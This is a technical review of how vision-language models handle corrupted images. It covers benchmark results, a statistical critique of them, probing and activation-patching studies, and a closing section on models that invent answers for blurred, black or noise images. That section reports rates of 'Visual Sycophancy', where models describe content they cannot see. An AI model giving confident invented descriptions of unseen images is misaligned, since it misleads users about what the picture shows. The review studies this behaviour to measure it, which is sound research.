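| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | Mid | High | InternVL3.5: low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsample | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
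| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The largest drop for any model is 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B on the strongest upsampling. Mild glass blur lowers the nine models' average score by about 8 points, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowers it by 1.6.

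Turning the picture upside down lowers the score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Flips and inverted colours can change the correct answer, but the answer key stays the same. The drops therefore mix real errors with correct answers marked wrong, in unknown proportions. Saxena and colleagues treat the drops as failures to handle trivial changes.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

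Saxena and colleagues define visual gain as clean accuracy minus the no-image baseline,

$$VG = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{no image}},$$

and relative corruption error as the drop divided by that gain:

$$RCE = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{VG} \times 100\%.$$

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 90.2% on MMBench with clean images and 42.0% with no images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The most damaging corruption lowers its score by 30.2 points, to 60%. Its relative corruption error, the share of the visual gain lost, is therefore 30.2 / 48.2, or about 63%.

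The next table gives the MMBench results for all nine models. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, is each model's error rate on clean images as a percentage of Gemma's. Gemma is the reference model for mean corruption error (mCE).

| Model | Clean | Visual gain | Worst drop | Mean RCE | mCE | Clean error against Gemma's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 47.7 | 29.4 | 3.5% | 63 | 63 |
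| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 48.2 | 30.2 | 5.2% | 71 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 48.2 | 26.3 | 3.9% | 78 | 79 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 48.4 | 33.9 | 4.4% | 78 | 79 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 43.6 | 33.1 | 5.5% | 79 | 78 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 50.8 | 31.7 | 6.5% | 81 | 74 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 44.5 | 29.4 | 6.0% | 92 | 91 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 44.9 | 30.5 | 7.7% | 98 | 93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 44.1 | 32.1 | 6.4% | 100 | 100 |

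The values in the last two columns are close for most models. Saxena and colleagues use mCE to rank robustness, but here it mostly measures accuracy on clean images. Qwen3-VL-30B still ranks first by mean relative corruption error, and the two smaller InternVL models rank last.

Visual gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a small drop on MMMU-Pro is weak evidence of robustness. The two "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which reason at length before answering, can drop further there because they score higher on clean images. They lose nearly all of their advantage over the ordinary versions when each model faces its worst corruption. The 8B Thinking version falls from 50.0% to 26.9%, and the ordinary 8B version falls from 35.2% to 26.2%. For the 4B versions, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 0.3.

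### Which effects exceed chance

To save computing time, Saxena and colleagues sampled about a fifth of each test, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The published scores suggest that the totals were smaller. Qwen3-VL-4B's clean score of 31.5% on MMMU-Pro is impossible with 532 questions, while all nine clean scores are possible with 324. Gemma's drops on MMBench, published to two decimals, are possible with 853 questions but not with 869.

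Each model answers the same questions with clean and corrupted images, so only the answers that change contribute to the random error. If a share $h$ of all answers goes from right to wrong and a share $g$ from wrong to right, the drop is $h - g$, and its standard error on $n$ questions is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{h + g - (h-g)^2}{n}}.$$

With the published average shares, this gives the following errors for one model and one corruption:

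| Test and severity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | SE, stated sample | SE, inferred sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| MMBench, high | 6.3% | 1.8% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |
| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |

A difference should be at least about twice its standard error to be considered reliable. A one-point drop for a single model is smaller than that in every row. Saxena and colleagues sort drops into "benign" (up to 1 point) and "mild" (1 to 3 points), but these samples are too small to show which group many individual results belong in. The large effects are reliable, such as Qwen3-VL-8B's 8.2-point drop under mild glass blur, which has a standard error of about 1.2.

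The negative errors are much weaker evidence of a real effect. Qwen3-VL-4B has a mean relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, which Saxena and colleagues describe as corruption improving its performance. The absolute gain is half a point, or two to three questions. Averaging over 133 settings doesn't remove the uncertainty, because every setting is compared with the same clean run. If the model scored slightly low on that run by chance, most corruptions will appear to help.

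The same model also has the only two errors above 100%, which would mean that it does worse with a corrupted image than with no image. In both cases the drop is 7.4 points and the visual gain is 7.1 points. The difference is one or two questions, far too few to justify calling the corruptions "truly adversarial", as Saxena and colleagues do.

They also find that accuracy does not fall steadily as severity rises for 30% of model-corruption combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals reflect real behaviour because the corruptions are the same in every run, but the choice of questions is still random. If a corruption has no effect, its scores at the three severity levels will be in arbitrary order, and five of the six possible orders count as a reversal (ties make the rate somewhat lower). Most corruptions have almost no effect at low severity, so chance probably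 explains many of the reversals.

Glass blur is the best candidate for a corruption that really does lower scores less at high severity than at low severity. Its average drop shrinks from about 8 points to under 6, and the drop shrinks in all four families.

### What glass blur and upsampling do to the pixels

As Usama and colleagues explain, glass blur shuffles pixels within small neighbourhoods. VLM-RobustBench's appendix lists only the width of the accompanying blur, which is 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 at the three severities. Plain Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.5 pixels is not among any model's five worst low-severity corruptions, so the shuffling must cause most of the damage. If the range of the shuffling stays the same at all three severities, a wider blur would smooth over some of the jagged edges it creates. Images with "high" glass blur could then be easier to read, and the reversal would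 come from how the software defines severity.

"Upsample" is harder to interpret because the appendix gives enlargement factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 but not what happens to the enlarged image. If the software keeps the whole image, the model receives the same content with softer edges, and preprocessing may shrink it back. If the software crops it to the original size, a factor of 6 leaves only 1/36 of the picture.

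The scores suggest that the enlarged images were cropped. Downsampling to 15% of the original width and height discards about 98% of the pixels but lowers scores by only 5 to 10 points, depending on the family. Enlargement discards nothing, so it would be strange if it alone lowered them by 30. All nine models also lose similar amounts, although they handle large images differently. Until the code can be checked for cropping, the 34-point drop is weak evidence that interpolation itself does serious harm.

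### Visible damage and lost accuracy

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how damaged an image looks to people is a poor predictor of how many answers a model gets wrong. However, they did not have people rate the images, and part of their argument relies on comparing severity labels that were never on a common scale, such as "low" glass blur and "high" JPEG compression. Within a single corruption type, severity predicts the drop in score fairly well on MMBench, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation is 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where the drops are smaller and the scores noisier.

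The contrast between darkness and glass blur is more reliable. The appendix lists a 4.0-point loss for the Qwen models under strong darkening, which conflicts with the average of 1.6 and can't be right, because only 3.1% of their answers changed from right to wrong. Across all nine models, 4.2% of answers changed from right to wrong, so the average drop can't be more than 4.2 points. Even that maximum is about half the loss from mild glass blur, although most people would find the mildly blurred images much easier to see.

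A likely reason is that software darkening preserves the arrangement of the pixels. Multiplying values from 0 to 255 by 0.1 leaves about 26 distinct levels per colour, which is enough to show most edges even if the image looks almost black to a person. Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur and elastic distortion do damage because they move pixels around, giving the encoder patches unlike those it learned from, but they did not test this.

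R-Bench offers a separate check because it defines strength by human perception. At low strength people can just notice the difference, at mid strength they notice it clearly but still understand the image, and at high strength it can mislead them. *Robust-R1* (2025) reports these scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Task | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.573 |
| Open questions | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.490 |
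| Captions | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.333 |

The score on open questions doesn't fall, even at a corruption strength that can mislead people. However, each question appears at only one strength, so the three columns use different questions, roughly 165 per task. The 7-point fall in the multiple-choice score from low to high strength has a standard error of about 5 points.

### Synthetic and real corruption

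These benchmarks use software to corrupt their images, except for R-Bench's photographs. Qiu and colleagues checked how closely synthetic motion blur resembles real blur. They added it, at the second of five severities, to 4,913 sharp photographs from RealBlur, a dataset that pairs each sharp photograph with a blurred one. They then compared the sets of images by FID, the distance measure used in the LAION-C study.

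| Comparison | FID |
|---|---|
| Real blur and synthetic blur | 15.9 |
| Sharp photographs and real blur | 22.9 |
| Sharp photographs and synthetic blur | 26.8 |

The synthetic blur is only modestly closer to real blur than the sharp photographs are, with an FID from real blur that is 69% of theirs, though Qiu and colleagues call it a faithful approximation. They didn't ask a model the same questions about the synthetic and real blurred images, which would show whether synthetic blur predicts the errors that real blur causes. They plan to add a validation set of real noise, blur and bad weather.

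R-Bench's results suggest that real corruption may lower scores more than simulated corruption. Its absolute scores are 0.584 for corruption of the scene and 0.589 for corruption of the camera, compared with 0.632 to 0.668 for the five stages that software simulates. But the stages contain different corruptions. For example, obstacles in front of the lens hide content instead of degrading it, and none of the simulated corruptions is equivalent. A fair test would be to photograph a scene in poor light, darken a clean photograph of it by the same amount, and compare the models' answers. The real photograph would also be noisy, so night-time photography probably lowers scores more than software darkening, which causes only a small loss.

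### Why the rankings disagree

| Benchmark | Most harmful | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|
| R-Bench | scene and camera corruptions | transmission and encoding errors |
| TextVQA (Usama and colleagues) | defocus blur, snow | – |
| GQA (Usama and colleagues) | frost, impulse noise | motion blur, brightness |
| MLLM-IC | blur, compression | rotation and similar changes, colour |
| VLM-RobustBench, MMBench | upsample, elastic distortion | autocontrast, JPEG compression |

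Some of the disagreement between the benchmarks comes from how they name corruptions. MLLM-IC finds geometric changes the mildest of its nine families, with an average accuracy of 63.9% against 65.0% on clean images, whereas VLM-RobustBench calls models "spatially fragile". MLLM-IC's geometric family contains only changes that treat the whole image alike, such as rotation. It classes local warping as shape change, for which accuracy is 59.3%. VLM-RobustBench shows the same pattern on MMBench, where rotation and shear do far less harm than elastic distortion, which bends parts of the image.

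Zoom blur raises a similar classification problem. Saxena and colleagues group it with the spatial and resampling corruptions, to which they attribute 65.5% of the drops above ten points on MMBench. If it were counted as a blur instead, its effect would support MLLM-IC's finding that blur does the most harm.

MLLM-IC and VLM-RobustBench results differ more for compression. In MLLM-IC, compression lowers average accuracy to 56.2%, nearly nine points below the clean score. In VLM-RobustBench, JPEG at quality 20 lowers the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point. MLLM-IC's severity levels span the full range of any setting that has fixed limits, so its strongest compression may be much heavier than quality 20. MLLM-IC also tests older models, several of which shrink every image to a small fixed size.

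A model's weak points also depend on the task. LLaVA-1.5 has different ones on TextVQA and GQA because a blur that hides small letters can leave a sofa recognisable. The strongest shot noise lowers Gemma's score by 12.9 points and InternVL's by 12.4, but Qwen's by only 5.1. A ranking of corruptions therefore applies only to a particular task, set of models and range of severities. Someone choosing a model for a warehouse camera would learn more by testing models on a few hundred of that camera's own pictures than from such a ranking.

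### Which models have published results

The general benchmarks cover few commercial models. R-Bench tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the 2024 Gemini Pro and Flash models, and MLLM-IC tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The only recent commercial model is GPT-5.4-mini, a small model tested in the ICML version of VLM-RobustBench. None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, any Claude model or any Gemini model newer than 2.0 Flash. They cover open models better. VLM-RobustBench includes Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3, but the largest of these in the preprint has 30 billion parameters.

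## Whether errors begin in the vision encoder or the language model

Benchmark scores show how many errors a corruption causes, but not which part of the model produces them. Suppose a user photographs a red traffic light at night and asks what colour it is, and the model answers "green" because of noise in the image. The encoder may have lost the information, so that its vectors no longer separate red lights from green ones. The encoder may instead have preserved the difference, but the projector or the language model fails to use it. A third possibility is that the language model detects the colour but overrides it with its language prior.

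These accounts predict different results when researchers look inside the model or replace part of it.

| Account | Classifier trained on the encoder's output | More robust encoder, same language model | Better language model, same encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder loses the information | fails where the model fails | helps | helps little |
| Projector or language model fails to use it | often succeeds where the model fails | helps little | helps |
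| Language prior overrides it | often succeeds where the model fails | helps little | helps if the new model relies less on its prior |

The language-prior account also predicts that wrong answers will match those the model gives without the image. A match is weak evidence by itself, because a model whose encoder had lost the colour would also fall back on its prior. The accounts can overlap. If corruption moves the image vectors, the information may survive in a form that the language model never learned to use. Retraining either component could then help.

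### Training a classifier on internal vectors

A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. They run the model on labelled images, save the vectors at one layer, train the probe to predict the labels, and compare its accuracy on new images with that of the model's own answers. *Response Wide Shut* applies this test to the encoder, the projector and the language model's output. If a probe on the encoder's vectors identifies a red light in an image and the model doesn't, the error arises after the encoder, in the projector or the language model.

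A successful probe shows that the information is present. A failed one may only mean that a simple classifier can't read it, which complicates comparisons between layers. Since the language model can't recover what the encoder dropped, its layers hold at most as much information about the image as the encoder's output. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $Z$ the encoder's output and $H$ the state of a later layer for a fixed question, then

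$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) likewise treats the encoder's features as a ceiling for everything after them.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found image vectors inside the language model that outperformed the encoder's output on six probing tasks. *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that image vectors became worse for classification in the middle layers. The improvement must mean that the information became easier to read, while the decline may only mean that it became harder to read. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that such differences don't amount to information loss, and that probe accuracy should be compared with accuracy on a control task. A common control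 is to train the probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

On ordinary images, probing mostly suggests that errors begin in the language model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared multimodal models with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The full models did much worse than their encoders and often scored near chance. Probes of every layer were about as accurate as the encoder readouts, so the visual information had not been lost along the way. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector, although the language model also has by far the most weights to adjust.

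In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to classify models' errors about objects' colour, material or shape. They estimate that in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the model had encoded the evidence but failed to use it (lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%).

It is unclear whether either finding holds for degraded images. The summary of *Hidden in plain sight* on its project website does not mention them, and Veikherman and colleagues' estimate is for errors in general. Corruption can add errors of both kinds, so the share of each may be quite different among the errors it causes.

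In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) averaged the projector's output over each image and trained a linear probe on clean images to recognise five kinds of scene, such as open roads and night drives. Across three small models and the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, the probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 57.6%. They then shifted and rescaled the corrupted vectors so that each dimension had the same mean and spread as on clean images, and accuracy rose to 84.0%. This adjustment is the same for every image, so it can't add information about any particular one. At least 72% of the probe's loss therefore came from vectors that had moved rather than from lost information.

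The same kind of adjustment, applied to every visual token, did not improve the models' own answers to 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, although corruption had lowered their scores by 8 to 12 points. This is not enough to conclude that the errors begin in the language model. Telling an open road from a night drive requires far less detail than answering most questions about a scene. Averaging over an image also cancels shifts that differ from token to token, whereas the language model receives them in full. The scene labels came from clustering the clean vectors, which makes the probe's task easier.

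In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the answers to MMBench questions. On blurred, noisy or dark images, probes on the image tokens deep in the language model kept 79% to 89% of their accuracy on clean images. The researchers chose corruption severities to lower each model's accuracy by about 15 points. A model that fell from 80% to 65% would keep 81% of its accuracy, so the probes may have lost about the same share of their accuracy as the models did.

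### Replacing the vision encoder

The direct way to test how much the encoder contributes to errors would be to replace it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This is hard because the projector learned to convert the vectors of one particular encoder. In practice, researchers retrain the projector and often the language model too, so any change in robustness may come partly from the retraining.

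Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA-type models with five encoders on the 15 common corruptions. One is the ordinary CLIP encoder, and the other four were trained against adversarial perturbations. The table shows the average fall in score from severity 1 to severity 5, calculated from the published results for individual corruptions. VQAv2 consists of general questions about photographs, and OKVQA consists of questions that also need outside knowledge.

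| Encoder | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.3% | 12.7% | 12.5% |
| FARE | 51.6% | 18.3% | 19.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 49.0% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| AdvXL-G | 34.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 35.7% | 13.9% | 13.2% |

Ordinary CLIP has the smallest average drop on all three tests. Malik and colleagues claim that the two AdvXL encoders are more robust only in comparison with FARE and Sim-CLIP, which is consistent with these figures.

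However, the metric, $(S_1 - S_5)/S_1$, compares only the scores at the lowest and highest severity, $S_1$ and $S_5$, so it misses any loss between the clean image and severity 1. Suppose one model scores 80 on clean images, 76 at severity 1 and 57 at severity 5, while another scores 80, 50 and 45. The metric gives a drop of 25% for the first model and only 10% for the second, even though the second scores lower at both severities. Without clean scores, the table can't show which encoder preserves the largest share of a model's clean performance.

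The encoder has some effect, because the same corruption lowers scores by very different amounts with different encoders. Reducing contrast lowers the caption score by 31% with CLIP and by 94% to 96% with the other four encoders. On VQAv2, it lowers the score by 13% with CLIP and by 31% to 39% with the others. Glass blur, which Saxena and colleagues suspect disrupts the encoder's patches, affects CLIP more on OKVQA, lowering the score by 36%, compared with 19% to 30% for the others.

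The choice of encoder can evidently change how much a corruption reduces performance, either directly or through the way the rest of the model adapts to the encoder. But a smaller drop with a new encoder doesn't prove that the old one had lost the information, because the new vectors may only be easier for the language model to use.

### Replacing the language model

The reverse test keeps the encoder fixed and changes the language model. If accuracy on corrupted images rises by more than the no-image baseline does, the encoder's output must have contained information that the old language model did not use. If it doesn't, the information may be missing, or both language models may have the same weakness.

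Tu and colleagues came closest to this design. They tested six LLaVA models, each pairing one of two encoders, CLIP ViT-L/14 or SigLIP, with one of three language models. Each model chose among four classes for an image, and the researchers compared the results with CLIP's zero-shot classification. LLaVA did better than CLIP on the ambiguous images, and its advantage was larger when the language model was Vicuna than when it was Mistral.

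The test images come from ImageNet-D, a set generated with a diffusion model to show objects with varied backgrounds, textures and materials. They are difficult but not corrupted, so the result doesn't show that a language model can make up for noise or blur. Part of LLaVA's advantage may also come from its language model receiving a vector for each image patch, whereas CLIP classifies from a single vector for the whole image.

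Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, damaged the image vectors instead of the image. They disabled some of the self-attention in three CLIP-based models, which left the image vectors with less context from the rest of the picture. The language model largely made up for the loss, but the other patches still held the missing context. Heavy noise or blur damages every patch, which may leave the language model with nothing from which to reconstruct that context.

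No published study appears to have changed the language model behind a fixed encoder and measured the effect on corrupted images.

### Inserting clean activations

Activation insertion, which most papers call activation patching, requires a clean and a corrupted copy of the same image. Researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean image and save its activations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer.
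2. Run it on the corrupted image.
3. Run it on the corrupted image again, overwrite some of the activations with the clean ones, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

*Where To Look?* (2026) expresses the effect as the share of the damage that the insertion repairs,

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{corr}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corr}}},$$

where $s$ is the score in each of the three runs. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

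Replacing the encoder's entire output with its output for the clean image necessarily restores the clean answer, because the language model then receives the same visual input as it would for the clean image. Piórczyński and colleagues use this replacement to check that their software works. It can't show where the error began, because it would correct the answer whether the encoder had lost the colour of the traffic light or the language model had failed to use a faint trace of it.

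Replacing only some activations shows more about how the damage is distributed. Piórczyński and colleagues replaced one component of the encoder at a time. Only one component, which carried most of its layer's output, restored more than about half of the lost margin between the right answer and the wrong ones. Under strong Gaussian noise, they had to restore about a third of the image patches, chosen at random, to recover half of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the damage is not confined to any small part of the representation.

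Bhutani and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They took images that led a model to the right answer when clean and a wrong one when degraded, then ranked the image tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards the right answer. In four models, restoring the top 12 to 23 tokens in the encoder corrected half as many answers as restoring all the image tokens.

The two results are compatible because a corruption can damage the whole image while a given question depends on a few parts of it. With randomly selected tokens, LLaVA-1.5 needed 127 of 576 (22%), which is closer to the one-third figure from Piórczyński and colleagues. Because the encoder mixes patches, a few clean tokens may also carry information from elsewhere in the clean image.

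Bhutani and colleagues also inserted clean image tokens at successive layers of the language model. Early insertion repaired 92% to 100% of the wrong answers, but late insertion repaired almost none. The effect fell below half at about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4. By then the language model had passed the relevant information on to the text tokens, and inserting clean text tokens repaired the answers instead.

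This limit shows how late an error can be repaired, but not where it started. Within each model, it varied by at most 1.44 layers across blur, noise and low light. Replacing the tokens of clean images with those of a plain grey picture also predicted the limit to within about 1.5 layers on average, without using any corrupted images. The limit therefore seems to depend mainly on how a model moves visual information and hardly at all on the corruption. The question of whether errors begin in the encoder or the language model barely applies to Gemma 4, which has no separate encoder and feeds the image directly into the language model through a linear projection.

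Other studies use the word "corrupted" for inputs that contain no usable picture. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the photograph with random pixels or a uniform black or white image. Such experiments can trace how visual information moves through a model, but they can't show whether the model neglects weak visual evidence, because the corrupted inputs contain no usable evidence.

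Two studies test the language-prior account in a similar way, by swapping activations between runs. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* took activations from a run on an image of a yellow banana and inserted them into a run on an image of a blue one. Inserting only the text-token activations changed at most 2% of the answers in nine models, while inserting the image-token activations produced most of the full effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image the same and swaps activations between a run prompted to answer from the picture and one prompted to answer from prior knowledge. In both studies, the visual evidence that conflicts with the prior is clear. Neither describes a test with degraded images, such as a blurred blue banana, which would show whether the prior gains influence as the evidence weakens.

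### Evidence by type of corruption

The clearest case is low contrast. When Piórczyński and colleagues shifted and rescaled activations at several layers of the encoder, InternVL3-2B regained 7.1 of the 10.2 points it had lost to low contrast, and Ovis2-4B regained 9.4 of 12.4. The adjustment is the same for every image, so the information it made usable must have survived at least the encoder's first block. A similar adjustment after the projector did not improve either model's score. The errors in these two models therefore probably arise inside the encoder, although the adjustment after the projector was also cruder because it ignored each token's position. Qwen2.5-VL-3B regained only 0.7 of 15.5 points, so this explanation may not extend to other models.

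Images with Gaussian noise still contain much of the evidence needed to answer questions about them. Bhutani and colleagues cleaned noisy images with Restormer, a denoising network that had access to neither the original images nor the questions. This corrected 26 of 46 repairable errors by LLaVA-1.5 and 47 of 67 by Qwen2-VL. The noisy images must therefore have contained enough evidence to answer many of the questions, perhaps supplemented by what Restormer had learned about typical photographs. In those cases the failure lies within the model, but the experiment can't show whether it begins in the encoder or the language model. The results also leave out any new errors that the cleaning may have caused.

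Motion blur and pixelation may destroy more information than noise does. In the scene-recognition test, shifting and rescaling the vectors recovered 82% of the probe's loss for noise, but only 36% for motion blur and 51% for pixelation. The remaining information may be gone, or the vectors may have changed in a way that this adjustment can't undo. Neither Piórczyński and colleagues nor Bhutani and colleagues identify a corruption whose errors come mainly from the language model, but they did not design their experiments to isolate the language model's share of the errors.

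A deciding test would use only the questions that a corruption turns from right to wrong. Researchers would train a probe to answer them from the encoder's separate visual tokens, with corrupted images in the training set so that it could learn to read vectors that had moved. Suppose each question has four options, and the probe answers a share $p$ of them correctly and guesses when it can't tell. The evidence then survived for about

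$$\frac{p - 1/4}{3/4}$$

of the questions. If the probe got 70% right, for example, the encoder had preserved the answer in about 60% of cases. Asking the same questions without the image would show which wrong answers match the language prior, and a second language model trained on the same frozen encoder would show whether the surviving evidence is usable. No published study appears to have combined these steps for any type of corruption.

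## Invented content and confident answers from degraded, blank and noise images

When a road sign is blurred or scanned text is illegible, a model can reply that it can't read the words, or it can invent plausible ones. Only the invented words mislead the user, but most benchmarks score both replies as wrong.

### How the language prior fills the gap

When the visual evidence is weak, the wording of the question and the model's general knowledge determine the next word. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model may fill the gap with "volleyball", which is the more likely word based on the text alone.

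Bayes' rule shows how an ideal reasoner would combine the text $Q$ with the image $I$:

$$\frac{P(\text{soccer}\mid I,Q)}{P(\text{volleyball}\mid I,Q)} = \frac{P(\text{soccer}\mid Q)}{P(\text{volleyball}\mid Q)} \times \frac{P(I\mid \text{soccer},Q)}{P(I\mid \text{volleyball},Q)}.$$

Suppose the text favours volleyball by 9 to 1, and a sharp photograph favours soccer by 45 to 1. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 for soccer. If blur weakens the visual evidence to 3 to 1, the combined odds become 3 to 1 for volleyball. It is reasonable for a model to fall back on the prior in this case, and a person who saw only smudged figures on a beach might make the same guess, but the model is wrong to present the guess as something visible in the picture.

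Fang and colleagues measured the strength of the prior from the text alone, as

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w})}{P(\hat{w}) + P(w)},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the model's own completion without the image and $w$ the correct one. In all five open models they tested, a stronger prior went with more wrong completions once the image was present. Part of this association is probably built into the measure. If the model already finds the correct word without the image, then $\hat{w} = w$ and the score is 0.5, its lowest value, so the easiest captions automatically have the weakest priors.

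They also questioned four of the models about cases in which an undamaged photograph had failed to correct the text-only guess. The models confirmed that the right activity was in the picture 64% to 93% of the time, but rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time. The correct answer was always "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the second, so a general tendency to say yes could produce much of this difference.

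Language models also learn a good deal from text about how things look, before they receive any images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) found this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, and also found that a small amount of writing about the visual world provides most of the benefit. This helps explain why invented descriptions can be detailed and coherent.

### Degraded, blank, noise and missing images

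Studies of invented content use four different conditions, and papers often discuss them as if they were one.

| Condition | What the language model receives | Appropriate reply |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded image | visual tokens that keep part of the evidence | report what is still visible, with less confidence, and decline the rest |
| Blank image | visual tokens from a uniform picture | point out that the picture is blank |
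| Pure noise | visual tokens from random pixels | point out that nothing is recognisable |
| No image | the text only | point out that the image is missing |

Researchers like testing with blank and noise images because the right behaviour is obvious, whereas with a degraded image someone has to decide for each question whether the answer is still visible. But a black frame is also much easier to detect than a moderately blurred photograph, and a model may respond to it in ways it learned specifically for failed uploads.

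Even blank and noise images give different results. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) replaced photographs with black images and then with Gaussian noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented an answer for 46% of the black images and 68% of the noise images, whereas the 72-billion-parameter version did so more often for black images (40%) than for noise (9%). A result from one of these conditions is therefore weak evidence about the other, and even weaker evidence about blur or compression.

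### Replies to black images

Hong and Quan asked nine open models 1,000 questions each, about spatial relations, counts, outside knowledge and whether an object was present. They used three tests to sort the 9,000 model-question pairs into four types.

1. **Does the black image register?** They took fixed statements such as "The image is completely black" and measured how much more probable each became when the black image replaced the photograph. If $S(a)$ is the average log-probability per token of statement $a$, the score is
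$$\text{LAD} = \max_a \big[S(a \mid \text{black}, Q) - S(a \mid \text{photo}, Q)\big].$$
The threshold is 1.5, which means that the probability per token rises about 4.5-fold.
2. **Does the image affect the answer?** They compared the model's next-token probabilities with the photograph and with the black image, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. They averaged it over the 30% of positions where it was largest and set the threshold at 1.0. They call this score VNS.
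3. **What does the model reply to the black image?** A separate language model judged whether the reply gave a content answer or a refusal.

| Type | LAD | VNS | Reply to the black image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Blindness | up to 1.5 | – | – | 5.6% |
| Language Shortcut | above 1.5 | up to 1.0 | – | 18.6% |
| Visual Sycophancy | above 1.5 | above 1.0 | content answer | 28.1% |
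| Robust Refusal | above 1.5 | above 1.0 | refusal | 47.8% |

"Sycophancy" is a loose term here, as Hong and Quan acknowledge, because no user pressured the model. The 28.1% excludes invented answers in the top two rows, where most pairs also contain one. Averaged over the nine models, the total share of invented answers is 46.6% for black images and 38.3% for noise.

| Model | Invented answer, black | Invented answer, noise | Visual Sycophancy | Robust Refusal |
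|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 4.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 57.8% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 57.5% | 40.2% | 18.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% | 71.8% | 8.1% |
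| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% | 31.9% | 0.1% |

All nine models score between 67% and 76% on the original photographs, so ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of how often a model invents answers. Molmo2-4B is more accurate than LLaVA-NeXT-7B but invents an answer for almost every black image.

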